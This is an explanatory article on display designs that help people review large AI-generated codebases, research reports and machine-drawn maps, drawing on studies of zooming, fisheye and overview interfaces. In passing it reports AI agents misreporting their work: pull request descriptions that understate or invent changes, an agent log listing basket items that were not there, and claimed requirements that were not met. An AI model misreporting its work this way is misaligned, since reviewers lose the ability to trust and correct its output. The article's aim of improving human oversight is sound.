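# Interfaces for reviewing large AI-generated codebases, documents and maps

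## What reviewing a large AI output involves

A review interface is the display a person uses to check work before accepting it. AI systems now produce codebases, reports and maps that do not fit on a screen and that few people have time to read in full. The reviewer therefore sees some of the output closely and the rest in outline or not at all, and must still decide whether to accept, correct or reject it. The choice of which parts to show in detail affects which errors the reviewer comes across.

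Reviewing a large AI output is a form of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when necessary. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, but people also monitor and intervene whenever they check an AI system's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) points out that users must find an error before they can fix it. For example, if an AI system books museum tickets for the wrong day, the user can change the booking only after noticing the date.

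Checking everything becomes impractical even for fairly small outputs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science two exercises with 41 AI-graded student answers each and 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants still went through the tests one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Those answers were short and separate, but the parts of a codebase or long report depend on one another, so a reviewer who read each part once could still miss something.

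### Local errors and cross-part errors

A reviewer can find a local error, such as a wrong line of code, a wrong figure or a road drawn through a field, by looking at one place. A reviewer can find a cross-part error only by comparing two or more places or noticing that something is missing. A display that shows one place up close can therefore reveal local errors but will usually hide cross-part errors.

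A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project, edits its files and runs tools over many steps. Its user typically receives a diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from each file. The diff often comes with a written description, and together they form a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project.

Suppose a web shop stores its prices in euros and the owner asks an agent to store them in cents. If one line multiplies by 10 instead of 100, the error is local, and a careful reader of the diff can catch it. But suppose the agent converts the catalogue correctly and doesn't update the invoice module, which still treats prices as euros. A lamp priced at 1,999 cents will then appear on the invoice at 1,999 euros. Every line in the diff is correct, but the catalogue no longer matches the invoice module, which the diff doesn't show because that module didn't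 change.

A pull request's description can also disagree with its code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) documents descriptions that understate the scope of a change or claim changes that the diff does not contain. Severe mismatches affected only 1.7% of the pull requests, but those took 3.5 times as long to merge. The study recommends quick checks, such as whether the diff is empty or the description is too short for the amount of code. These should catch crude mismatches, but a fluent description of the wrong change would pass them.

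Many projects now contain instruction files, written in ordinary prose, that tell coding agents how to behave. Editing one sentence in such a file can change what an agent does across the whole project. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that touched these files and found that over 70% of the changes received no substantive review. Where an AI reviewer replaced a human one, it caught problems of surface structure but missed factual errors and instructions that were outdated or unnecessary. These omissions matter for proposals to have another agent do the reviewing, such as the one described in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). That agent would analyse every modified line, on the grounds that subtle defects in very large changes overwhelm human reviewers. It might well find the faulty multiplication, but it would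 have to look beyond the diff to find the fault in the invoice module, which has no modified lines.

Besides the diff, the reviewer may have a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, reasons and evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent's trace as containing its tool calls, their results, and a running commentary in plain language. A trace can help explain how an error arose, but the reviewer has to check it too. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering a pizza through a web-browsing agent believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed two.

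A deep research agent searches the web, collects pages and writes a structured report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses three criteria that a good report must meet together: its statements rest on the collected evidence, it is consistent across sources, and it completes the task. A reviewer can check the evidence one sentence at a time, but has to consider the whole report to judge the other two.

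*DeepFact* (2026) gives an example of a local error. A generated report named three "multi-hop" question sets, meaning sets whose questions require several linked facts, and stated that a research agent's makers had tested it on them. The makers had used all three, but one is not a multi-hop set. An AI checker marked the sentence as supported, while a human checker marked it as contradictory. *DeepFact* also lists errors that no single sentence would reveal, such as quoting studies with opposite trends as if they agreed, or leaving out known categories of the report's subject.

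Citations help a reviewer only when they lead to a source that supports the claim. *ReportBench* (2025) found a claim in one generated report whose link did not resolve, so there was no text to check it against. In another, the system credited a finding to an author who had written on the subject but whose paper was not among the report's references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark by Du and colleagues, in which the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for the weakest system named and 94% for the strongest. Even at 94%, if errors are independent, only about one in 22 reports with fifty citations would have all of them right. A reviewer therefore needs to find where the errors are, since there will nearly always be some.

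Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, with an orchestrator that directs the others and assembles their results. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and Wang, 2026) reports that in one such system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of those errors were hallucinations (invented content), and the rest were citation mistakes. Error rates were generally high, except among agents that summarised a single document. A reviewer who compares one summary with one document may therefore be checking the most reliable stage of the process.

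OpenStreetMap is a world map that volunteers edit. Rapid, an OpenStreetMap editing tool developed by Meta, shows machine-drawn roads and buildings in magenta over the existing map. The mapper selects one, clicks to add it, and can then adjust its shape and labels. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Rapid* page, development appears to have stopped in April 2026, though the tool still runs. The page's instructions are to review every building, because the outlines will probably not divide terraced rows properly into separate houses. This error is local, so accepting or rejecting items one at a time suits it well enough.

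It suits roads less well. Jeff Underwood, then working on Facebook's road mapping, wrote in *So how does the Facebook's AI Assisted Road Import Process work?* (2018) that a machine-drawn file no one has edited will often contain disconnected roads and gaps in the network. Each stretch of road may be in the right place, so a reviewer has to follow the route to find that two stretches don't meet.

A small gap in a machine-drawn road hardly changes a score that counts correctly drawn pixels, but it can send a driver on a long detour, as *CNN-Based Semantic Change Detection in Satellite Imagery* (2020) explains. A 10-metre gap in a 5-kilometre road removes 0.2% of its length, but if the gap is on the only bridge, it cuts the town in two. *SpaceNet* (2018) introduced a score based on routes instead. It takes pairs of points, computes the shortest path between them on the true map and on the machine-drawn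 one, and adds up the differences in length. A missing path counts as the largest possible difference, 1.0. A missing junction on many routes therefore counts as a much larger error than a missing cul-de-sac. *GLD-Road* (2025) still reports this score for new road-drawing methods. There is much less evidence about human reviewers of maps. *AI-assisted mapping*, by the Heidelberg geoinformation institute HeiGIT, describes an experiment with 37 mappers in Ghana. It says that validators increasingly face more data than they can realistically review, and that it is an open question whether they improve machine-drawn features, make them worse or simply approve them.

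"Local" describes where an error is visible, not how easy it is to spot. A wrong figure looks just like a right one until someone opens the source. Whether an error is local also depends on how much the reviewer can see at once. Two inconsistent functions are easier to compare on one screen than in different files.

### Four families of display

*A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces*, by Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson, provides the standard classification of displays that combine close and distant views. Its product examples date from 2007, but its categories apply to any material, including AI-generated codebases, because they are based on how a screen uses space and time.

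An overview+detail interface shows a small picture of the whole and an enlarged part at the same time, in separate areas of the screen. PowerPoint, for example, shows a column of thumbnails beside the current slide. The reader has to work out how the two views correspond, and the overview takes up space that the detail view could use.

Zooming shows the whole and the part at different times in the same area, as when someone enlarges a page in Adobe Reader and shrinks it again. Each view gets the full screen, but the reader has to remember the previous one. Semantic zooming changes what is shown as well as its size. For example, an online map adds street names as the user zooms in, and a code viewer could show a one-line purpose for each file when zoomed out and the full code when zoomed in.

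Focus+context displays show the part under examination in full within a reduced version of its surroundings, rather than separating the two. In the Mac OS X Dock, for instance, icons grow as the cursor approaches. Some of these displays distort sizes and distances, which makes directions and distances harder to judge and is a clear drawback on a map. Others leave items out, so they depend on a good choice of what to hide. A fisheye view of a program, for example, can hide blocks of code according to their general importance and their distance from the reader's current position.

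Cues change how items look without changing the layout. Search highlighting on a web page is a common example, and warnings or confidence labels on AI output work the same way. Cues can be combined with any of the other three, so a comparison of two products may not separate the effects of layout and cues.

Cockburn and colleagues conclude that none of these approaches is ideal and that results depend heavily on the task. One way to define a reviewer's task more precisely is by whether it is local or cross-part. Thumbnails of a report can show that a section is missing, but they are too small for the reviewer to read a wrong figure. Enlarging a road junction on a map shows whether two lines meet there, but doesn't show the next junction.

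### What studies measure

Researchers have to measure an outcome to say that one display is better than another. The studies use six main outcomes, but rarely all in the same experiment.

| Outcome | What it records | How researchers usually obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of wrong outputs, or of errors in an output, that the reviewer identifies as wrong | Include outputs known to be wrong |
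| False alarms | Correct outputs, or correct parts, that the reviewer marks as wrong | Mix in correct material |
| Time | How long the reviewer takes to decide or to find an error | Time each task |
| Comprehension | How well the reviewer understands the content | Ask questions or request a summary |
| Confidence | How sure the reviewer is of a decision | Ask for a rating, for example from 1 to 7 |
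| Preference | Which display the reviewer would rather use | Ask for a ranking after a trial of each |

Detection rate and false alarms belong together. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate and is of no use. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to treat the task with signal detection theory, a method that separates how well people can tell errors from sound work (sensitivity) from how readily they report an error (response bias, or criterion). With H for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, the usual formulas are:

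- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the reviewer can tell good work from bad more easily. A lower c means the reviewer rejects work more readily.

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. The first catches 12 of the wrong ones and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones. The second catches 16 and rejects 20 correct ones. They are about equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones (d′ is about 1.5 for both), but the second rejects more readily (c, which is higher for reviewers more reluctant to reject, is about 0.5 for the first and −0.1 for the second). The second reviewer catches a third more errors but has lower overall accuracy, with 76 right decisions against 84. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models did the overseeing, points out that a single accuracy score cannot separate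 a reviewer's ability to detect errors from their readiness to reject. Which reviewer is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed fault in a payment system may justify many needless checks, while a volunteer mapper who rejects a quarter of the correct roads is discarding good work.

The display people read fastest can also differ from the one they understand best or prefer. Hiding text saves reading time, but the hidden text goes unread. In an experiment that Cockburn and colleagues review, people read scientific documents fastest in a fisheye view. They understood them best with an overview beside the text, but also took longest with that display. Preference depends more on comfort than on performance. In a map study from the same review, participants liked having an overview because it helped them keep their bearings, although it slowed them down in one version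 of the map.

A display can raise reviewers' confidence without helping them find errors, so confidence is the outcome to interpret most carefully. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed a task's requirements, with a green tick for each one the agent claimed to have met. People who found the errors found them sooner than with the ordinary trace, but overall accuracy barely changed. People who accepted a wrong answer, which researchers call overreliance, were more confident in it than with the ordinary trace. The ticks may be part of the reason, because they appeared even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The study had only twelve participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

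## What models of memory and navigation predict

Most of the theory about these displays dates from the 1980s to the 2000s, when designers were trying to fit large files, maps and databases onto small screens. The models describe what people want to see, how they move around, and how much they can remember as they do. Only the newest model concerns AI output, but all of them have implications for which errors a reviewer will come across. The web shop is a useful test case because its agent converts the catalogue's prices to cents but leaves the invoice module in euros.

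### Choosing what to show

*Generalized Fisheye Views* (Furnas, 1986) starts from the observation that people tend to know their own surroundings in detail but only the major landmarks farther away. When Furnas asked people in New Jersey and Texas which ten states a newly arrived child should know about, both groups named states such as New York and California, but Texans also listed Arkansas and New Jerseyans listed Connecticut. Employees of a large company knew the heads of nearby departments but only the vice presidents of remote divisions.

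Furnas turned this pattern into a rule for deciding what a screen should show. Each item x gets a score, its degree of interest, which depends on the item y that the reader is looking at:

DOI(x|y) = API(x) − D(x,y)

API(x) is the a priori importance of item x, which doesn't depend on the reader's focus, y. D(x,y) is the distance between x and y. The display shows every item whose score meets a chosen threshold. For a tree, Furnas sets importance to minus the item's depth and measures distance in links.

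A software project is a tree of this kind, with the project at depth 0, folders at depth 1, files at depth 2 and functions at depth 3. Suppose the reviewer is reading the function that converts the catalogue's prices.

| Item | Importance | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function in focus | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Its file | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Its top-level folder | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| The project | 0 | 3 | −3 |
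| Another function in the same file | −3 | 2 | −5 |
| Another file in the same folder | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| Another top-level folder | −1 | 4 | −5 |
| A file in another top-level folder | −2 | 5 | −7 |
| A function in another top-level folder | −3 | 6 | −9 |

The focus and everything above it tie at −3, because each step up the tree adds one point for importance and subtracts one for distance. A threshold of −5 also shows the neighbours of each of these items at its own level. In a project of ten folders, each with ten files of ten functions, the reviewer sees 31 of 1,111 items, which easily fit on a screen. The invoice folder appears by name, but the function that prints the price on the invoice scores −9 and stays hidden.

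If the agent had edited that function and made a mistake there, the reviewer would not see the edit. Furnas lets a designer set the importance of each item separately, so a review tool could give changed code extra points. The function would need at least 4 extra points to reach the threshold, and its file would need 2, or the function would appear without its file's name. This works for a handful of edits, but if the agent changed 300 functions, all 300 would appear and the display would again be too long to read.

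In the web shop, though, the agent never touched the invoice function, so extra points for changed code would not reveal it. A different measure of distance would, and the formula allows one because it works on any structure in which distance has a meaning, including general networks. If two functions that use the same price field count as one link apart, the invoice function scores −3 − 1 = −4 and appears on the screen. Measuring distance by dependencies can therefore expose a cross-part error that can stay hidden when distance follows the folders.

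Furnas tested fisheye views on 20 people, using an unfamiliar botanical classification. He showed them views of two parts of it and asked which part came first. They were right 52% of the time with two ordinary 22-line windows (about the same as guessing), 64% with one ordinary window and one fisheye view, and 75% with two fisheye views. This is not surprising, because the fisheye views contained the headings that the answer depended on. The experiment tested finding one's place rather than finding mistakes. Furnas also noticed that people who had lived in two states knew both in detail, and he suggested that some displays might need two points of focus. A reviewer needs such a display to compare the catalogue with the invoice module.

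Twenty years later, Furnas returned to the formula in *A fisheye follow-up* (2006), arguing that several existing techniques show related subsets of the material and differ only in how they show them. As Cockburn and colleagues summarise the argument, designers had concentrated on how to draw information, while users care mainly about which information appears. Comparisons between layouts are therefore harder to interpret. If programmers do better with a fisheye code editor than with a plain one, the reason may be the lines it selected, and a plain list of the same lines might have worked as well.

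The argument also applies to text-only displays. Furnas suggested in 1986 that a fisheye view could be written as prose. An AI-written summary of a pull request is a selection in this sense, and its reader depends on the choice of what to leave out as much as the user of a fisheye editor does.

### Zooming and losing one's place

*Space-Scale Diagrams* (Furnas and Bederson, 1995) introduced a way to draw the paths people take when they zoom and pan. The diagram stacks copies of a flat picture at every possible magnification, smallest at the bottom, to form an upside-down pyramid. The screen is a window of fixed size that moves up through the stack when the user zooms in and sideways when the user pans. Near the top, the picture is far wider than the window, so a short distance on the ground takes many screens to cross.

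Suppose a map reviewer needs a view 1 kilometre wide to check whether two roads meet, and the next doubtful junction is 50 kilometres away. Panning there takes 50 screens. The reviewer will probably zoom out until both junctions fit and then zoom in on the second, because that is much quicker. But the intermediate views are too coarse for checking. When 50 kilometres fill a screen 1,000 pixels wide, a 10-metre gap in a road, such as a broken bridge, takes up a fifth of a pixel, so the reviewer can't see it even when passing directly over it.

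Zooming in can disorient people, a problem Susanne Jul and Furnas called desert fog. Cockburn and colleagues attribute it to landmarks moving farther apart as magnification increases, until none remains in view. A map reviewer who sees only an empty field cannot tell which way the nearest road lies. Code can have the same effect when the screen shows forty lines from the middle of a long function but not the function's name or file.

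Jul and Furnas proposed marking "critical zones", regions where zooming in is certain to reveal more. Bederson suggested designing the controls so that users cannot reach empty places. Both remedies suit someone looking for existing content. But a reviewer who suspects that a road is missing has to visit the place where it should be, and Bederson's remedy could prevent that.

Designers of zooming interfaces also hoped that people would remember where things were, as they do with papers on a desk. Bederson, who built several of these interfaces, came to doubt this for large collections. He said in a 2012 interview that people can't remember the position of 10,000 things and are better off scanning a list (quoted in Stasko, 2016, *Overview and Detail + Focus and Context*). A codebase can easily have 10,000 files, so his remark counts against expecting reviewers to learn a map of one.

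### Comparing two distant places

The model with the most direct bearing on cross-part errors comes from Plumlee and Ware (2006), in *Zooming Versus Multiple Window Interfaces*. It treats a comparison as a series of visits to the places that someone is comparing:

T = S + Σ (Bᵢ + Dᵢ), summed over visits i = 1 to V

T is the total time, S the time to set up the display, and V the number of visits. For each visit, Bᵢ is the time to get there and Dᵢ the time spent looking.

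The number of visits needed to compare two groups of objects depends on visual working memory, which holds what a person has just seen for a few seconds. In earlier experiments, it held about three simple objects. If each group contains n objects and memory holds M, confirming that the groups match takes n/M visits, rounded up. For two groups of seven objects, that is three visits when memory holds three.

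Plumlee and Ware applied the model to clusters of coloured shapes scattered over a large background. Participants had to find which of six clusters matched a sample, and each of the other five differed from it in a single shape. In one version they zoomed in and out. In the other, an overview stayed on the screen and they opened two detail windows, one for the sample and one for the cluster under examination. The estimates were 6 seconds for each visit by zooming and 0.9 seconds for each glance between windows, but setting up the windows took 20 seconds. With a memory of three objects, the model gives these times in seconds:

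- zooming: T = 15.5 + 4.5n
- two windows: T = 29.0 + 0.7n

The model predicts that zooming and using windows take the same time at just under 3.6 shapes. In an experiment with 20 people, zooming was faster for one or two shapes, windows were faster for five or seven, and the crossover fell between three and four, as predicted.

The model has no term for mistakes, but people in the experiment made many, mostly while zooming. The experiment could record only one kind of mistake, declaring a match when a shape differed. The equivalent for a reviewer is accepting two inconsistent parts as consistent. People who zoomed seem to have stopped checking too soon. With seven shapes, they visited the cluster they chose 1.7 times on average. To answer perfectly, they would have needed two visits if they could hold three objects in memory, and four if they could hold only one.

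A second experiment tracked the eyes of ten people using the windows. They looked back and forth more often than they would have needed to even if they could remember only one object at a time. Plumlee and Ware conclude that people check one object at a time when looking again takes almost no time, and that when each look is slow, they try to remember more and give up earlier. People using windows still gave a wrong answer in 13.5% of trials with seven shapes, even after excluding two participants who spent less time looking than the others.

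This evidence comes from laboratory tasks with coloured shapes, and Plumlee and Ware note that error rates depend heavily on motivation. Still, it suggests that a layout could plausibly cause missed errors, because people settle for fewer comparisons when moving between two places is slow.

For designers, Plumlee and Ware reduce the model to about 1 second per object with windows and 5 seconds with zooming. C is the number of simple objects that someone has to compare:

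- windows: T = S(windows) + C
- zooming: T = S(zoom) + 5C

The web shop's reviewer might compare the catalogue function with the invoice function on eight details: field name, unit, number type, rounding, tax, discount, currency symbol and decimal places. In the experiment, set-up took 2 seconds for zooming and 22 for windows. If each detail then takes 5 seconds with zooming and 1 second with windows, the comparison takes 42 seconds with zooming and 30 with windows. For only three details, zooming is faster, at 17 seconds against 25. The two methods take the same time for five details. In an editor where both files are already open side by side, windows need almost no set-up and are faster from the first detail. Plumlee and Ware expect the crossover to lie between two and seven objects in most applications, depending mainly on how quickly people can set up each display.

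Code may be easier to remember than shapes. Plumlee and Ware had participants silently repeat "cat, giraffe, mouse, mole" to keep their verbal memory busy. This made them slightly slower when zooming but not when using windows, so some had evidently been remembering the shapes as words. A programmer can remember "price in cents" as a phrase, but the exact form of a road junction has no short name. The limit on visual memory should therefore matter more for reviewers of maps than for reviewers of code.

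The advantage of windows in this model also comes from the second detail window, not from the overview. An ordinary overview+detail display has only one detail view, so a reviewer comparing two functions must still move it back and forth. Plumlee and Ware cite claims that an overview works when the detail view magnifies it by up to 25 or 30 times. If the detail view shows 50 lines of code, an overview at a factor of 30 covers 1,500 lines, about the length of one large file. A whole codebase would need several levels of overview, or an overview that shows names instead of miniature code.

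### Labels, transitions and closeness

People usually decide where to go next by reading labels. Pirolli, Card and Van Der Wege, as quoted by Cockburn and colleagues, define information scent as how strongly a label indicates that a path leads to something useful. For someone checking a change of currency unit, a file called "invoice_prices" has a strong scent and a file called "utils2" has almost none. The theory predicts that reviewers will open the first and skip the second, even if the second contains the error.

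The AI system that did the work often writes the labels too, including the names of new files, the pull request description and the report's headings. A description that understates the scope of a change weakens the scent of the parts it omits, so reviewers are least likely to visit the places where the description is wrong. Labels from an independent source, such as a list of every file that reads the price field, would not have this weakness.

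A reviewer who follows a label has to make sense of the new view. David Woods, who studied how operators work with computer displays, used the term visual momentum for how easily a person can take in a new display after leaving the previous one. The idea comes from film editing, where a cut can be easy to follow or confusing. Landmarks that appear in both views increase visual momentum, and so does some overlap between the views. Animated transitions can also help, and the research that Cockburn and colleagues review suggests making them last 0.3 to 1 second.

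If a citation link in a generated report opens a 60-page PDF at its cover, the reviewer has to find the passage while remembering the claim. Opening the PDF at the passage, with the claim still visible beside it, lets the reviewer start comparing them immediately. Plumlee and Ware's model also supports this design, since a faster transition reduces B. Going straight to the passage carries some risk, because the reviewer may miss a qualification two paragraphs earlier that changes what it means.

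Under Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell's proximity compatibility principle, a display should put items close together when a task requires people to combine them. If the task requires attention to only one item, the others should be clearly separate, because they distract. A display can also make items "close" by giving them the same colour, drawing a line between them or making them parts of one graphic. Researchers have tested the principle with control-room displays.

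Under the principle, each kind of error should have a different display. A wrong figure in a report is easiest to check in a plain view of the figure and its source. For the mismatch between catalogue and invoice, the display should show both pieces of code together, or at least use the same colour for every use of the price field. The colour would help reviewers with the mismatch but slightly clutter the view for someone checking a single line.

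### An overview on the screen and in the mind

All these displays are supposed to give the reviewer an overview, but "overview" has two meanings. In *The notion of overview in information visualization*, Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011) distinguish a component of the screen, such as a column of thumbnails, from the viewer's awareness of what a body of information contains, how it fits together or how it is changing. They classified 1,391 sentences containing the word from 60 research papers, and found that 81% referred to the component and 14% to the awareness. Papers on overview+detail displays rarely discussed whether the component produced the awareness, and seemed to assume that it did.

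A reviewer can have a map of the codebase on screen for hours and still not know that the invoice module uses the catalogue's prices. An experiment could test this by hiding the map and asking participants which modules would break if the unit of those prices changed. Their answers would measure their overview of the codebase better than whether they looked at the map or liked it.

A reviewer of an agent's work most needs to know what has changed and what should have changed with it, yet only four of the 1,391 sentences were about awareness of changes. Hornbæk and Hertzum also quote an older description by Greene and colleagues, who say a good overview lets people see what kinds of things a collection does not contain. Thumbnails alone can't do this for someone who doesn't know what should be there. For example, readers won't notice that a report on heat pumps has no chapter on running costs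 unless they expected one.

People can become aware of what material contains by being told about it, as in a summary, or by working with it. A programmer who adds currency conversion by hand will probably search for every use of the price field and discover that the invoice module uses it. Someone who reviews the finished diff has not done that search, so they may need more help from the display than the programmer would have.

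### The cost of checking

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) model the whole cycle of working with a generative AI system in *Validatory Visualization for Human-GenAI Co-Creation*. The user tells the system what to do, the system generates an output, and the user validates it. The task is complete if the output is acceptable. Otherwise, the user either repairs it by hand or starts again with a new instruction.

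Let L be the cost of one round of steering, generation and validation, and R the cost of a repair. In any round, the output is acceptable with probability a, and the user repairs it with probability r. The expected total cost is then:

C = (L + rR) / (a + r)

Suppose a programmer spends 5 minutes writing the instruction, 5 minutes waiting and 20 minutes checking the result, so L is 30 minutes. Half the outputs are acceptable, 30% need a repair that takes another 30 minutes, and the remaining 20% must be redone from the start. The expected time is (30 + 9) / 0.8, or about 49 minutes. If writing the code by hand would take two hours, the AI system saves more than half the time. A display that cuts checking to 10 minutes reduces the expected time to about 36 minutes.

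Zhang and colleagues derive two useful results from the formula. First, AI assistance can save effort only if checking an output takes less effort than producing it by hand, which isn't true of every task. For example, it is easy to write a program that stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Second, improving the AI system can save only a limited amount of effort if each round still takes as much effort as before. With a 30-minute round and a two-hour manual task, even a system that is always right saves at most 75% of the time. The formula sets no such limit for better interfaces, but only because it allows the effort of a round and a repair to fall to zero, which for checking would mean reading nothing.

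The formula treats the user's decision as always correct, so it leaves out the time lost when a user accepts a wrong output. In the example above, the faster display saves 12.5 minutes per task. If it also raises the chance of accepting a faulty change by 5 percentage points, and each such fault later takes ten hours to find and fix, the expected loss is 30 minutes per task, more than the display saves. Although their formula omits these risks, Zhang and colleagues recognise that people tend to accept what a system offers, and recommend showing uncertainty and offering several alternatives. They also warn that people who have not explored a dataset may be unable to judge an analysis of it.

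### Where the predictions conflict

The predictions differ most on how to show distant material. A fisheye view that measures distance by folder removes remote details to make room for nearby ones. Plumlee and Ware's model and the proximity compatibility principle both imply that two remote details should appear side by side when someone has to compare them. Measuring distance by dependency resolves this conflict for the web shop, because the price field connects the two functions. It would not help with a report that gives one population figure in its introduction and another in an appendix, unless a tool had already identified both as figures for the same town.

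The models also differ on whether less effort is always better. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, any reduction in checking time is an improvement. Hornbæk and Hertzum's account allows that people may gain awareness through active work, which takes time. Plumlee and Ware's results suggest a compromise in which each look takes less time and people use the time saved to look more often. Participants with two windows did this without being told to. Plumlee and Ware's model does not cover motivation, so it cannot predict whether a busy reviewer would do the same or just finish earlier.

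Zooming should be at least as good as windows for a single local item, because it takes less set-up and leaves the whole screen for the detail. Windows should be better for comparing more than a few items. Reviewers rarely know in advance which kind of error an output contains, so they usually can't use these predictions to choose which display to open first.

These models mostly predict time and ease of movement. None predicts detection or false-alarm rates, so they cannot show whether a display would improve a reviewer's sensitivity or only make the reviewer more willing to reject.

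These models also assume that people know what they are looking for. Plumlee and Ware's participants knew which clusters to compare, and Furnas showed his participants the two parts he was asking about. Nobody tells the web shop's reviewer to compare the catalogue with the invoice module. A project with 1,000 functions contains 499,500 pairs, and comparing them all at 30 seconds each would take more than 4,000 hours. The choice between zooming and windows matters only after the reviewer has thought of the right pair.

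## Experiments with maps, networks and control-room displays

Researchers have compared these layouts in laboratories since about 1990, mostly by timing people as they look for things. Two reviews have tried to turn the results into advice for designers, but neither identifies a best layout. Cockburn and colleagues, who compare whole layouts, report a few recurring patterns, such as that people usually like having an overview and that zooming is easy to implement badly. But they found no clear guidelines in the research, and they advise designers to use their own judgement.

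Lam and Munzner (2010), in *A Guide to Visual Multi-Level Interface Design*, argue that comparisons of whole layouts are too coarse to help designers because they don't show which feature made the difference. They analyzed 22 experiments feature by feature and drew three guidelines. A display should have as many levels of detail as the material has. The outline should contain only what the task requires. Outline and detail should appear together when the answer, or the clues to it, lie at more than one level; otherwise, switching between them may be better.

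In the web shop, a reviewer looking for a wrong multiplication needs only the code, so a single view is enough. A reviewer looking for the invoice fault needs the outline to see which modules use the price field, and then two pieces of code, so by this rule the screen should show both the outline and the code.

Extra levels take effort to use because people must work out how the views relate, and Lam and Munzner found that participants often avoided this effort when they could. In one experiment with line graphs, participants could expand all the compressed graphs to full size with a single key press, and they did so in 58% of trials. Many experiments have no such key and don't record which view people are using. Some of them may have shown no difference between two layouts because participants used both in the same way.

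### Maps with and without an overview

In 2002, Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant tested whether people who can zoom also need an overview. Thirty-two people answered questions about maps of Washington State and Montana, such as which county in an area had the most cities. They could zoom and pan on both maps, and on one they also had a small overview in the corner. The Washington map had three levels of labels. It showed county names at first, then added cities and then landmarks as people zoomed in. The Montana map had a single level of labels, which were too small to read until people zoomed in.

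On the Washington map, people took an average of 84 seconds to answer a question with the overview and 69 without it. On the Montana map, the times were almost the same (106 and 108 seconds). The overview made no difference to accuracy, but 26 of the 32 people preferred it. According to Lam and Munzner, people who had the overview remembered the Washington map less well.

Cockburn and colleagues report the experimenters' explanation that labels suited to each scale had made the overview redundant. Switching between the two windows also took effort. People used the overview in 55% of the tasks that offered it, and those tasks took 20% longer than the rest. The overview may not have caused the delay, because people may have turned to it when they were already having trouble with a question. Clumsy controls may also account for some of the delay. At the highest magnification, the box people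 dragged around the overview was only 13 by 10 pixels.

The comparison between the maps is even weaker because they showed different states. The labels probably caused the difference, but the experiment can't rule out something else about Washington.

A designer of a code viewer might still follow this evidence and improve the labels before adding an overview. A column of thumbnails may add little if the viewer already has semantic zooming. But reviewers who like an overview can keep it, since people using one on the Washington map took 15 seconds longer per question but were no less accurate.

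### Small and large displays

*Sizing Up Visualizations* (Jakobsen and Hornbæk, 2011) tested overview+detail, zooming and a fisheye lens on displays of 0.17, 1.5 and 13.8 megapixels, the largest of which was spread over six monitors. Nineteen people used every combination of interface and display size on city maps from OpenStreetMap. They had to click on a target, find the most expensive of three houses, and follow a road while clicking on every overpass. They could read the house prices only at full magnification.

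Tasks took an average of 7.9 seconds with overview+detail, 9.6 with zooming and 14.9 with the lens. Overview+detail was faster than zooming overall because people compared house prices in 9.1 seconds with it and 12.9 with zooming. It was no faster than zooming for finding a target or following a road. This fits Plumlee and Ware's model of comparison.

Larger displays sped up tasks only up to a point. Tasks took 15.1 seconds on the smallest display, 8.6 on the middle one and 8.8 on the largest. The lens was especially slow on the smallest display, at 24.7 seconds. On six monitors, people did less panning and zooming, but they had more screen to search and farther to move the mouse. Earlier experiments had found large displays faster. Jakobsen and Hornbæk suggest that this was partly because some of those experiments let people walk around in front of the screen or excluded search time from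 their results.

A reviewer with an ordinary monitor may therefore gain little from five more monitors, at least for this kind of map work. None of the map tasks required people to combine information from several scales. A larger display could help more with code, because it can hold more readable lines side by side.

People were right about 99% of the time with every layout, so the experiment can't show whether any layout prevents mistakes. A pulsing ring also surrounded each target and each house at every scale, which spared people much of the work of finding a problem. Someone reviewing a machine-drawn map can get that kind of help only for faults that software has already detected.

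### Networks, trees and hidden differences

One of the best results for focus+context comes from a display that doesn't distort the picture. Baudisch and colleagues (2002) surrounded a monitor with a cardboard frame and projected a larger, coarser continuation of the monitor's picture onto the frame. Cockburn and colleagues report that people working with a map of London and a circuit diagram were up to 56% faster with this display than with zooming or with an overview and a detail view on separate monitors. Baudisch's team attributed the difference to the time people lost switching between views.

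Some participants avoided the switching by zooming out once, memorising all the places they would need, and then visiting them in a planned order. This works for a few known places, but a reviewer looking for an unknown fault doesn't know which places to memorise.

In an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues (1996), twenty people repaired a telephone network by finding a broken link and routing around it. They took 58% longer with zooming than with a fisheye view. However, only the fisheye view could enlarge several parts of the network at once, and Cockburn and colleagues consider it unclear whether the fisheye or the several enlarged parts made the difference. There is some reason to suspect the enlarged parts, because someone who is routing around a break has to think about both of its ends and the links between them. Plumlee and Ware's experiment, in which the second detail window made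 comparison faster, also suggests this explanation.

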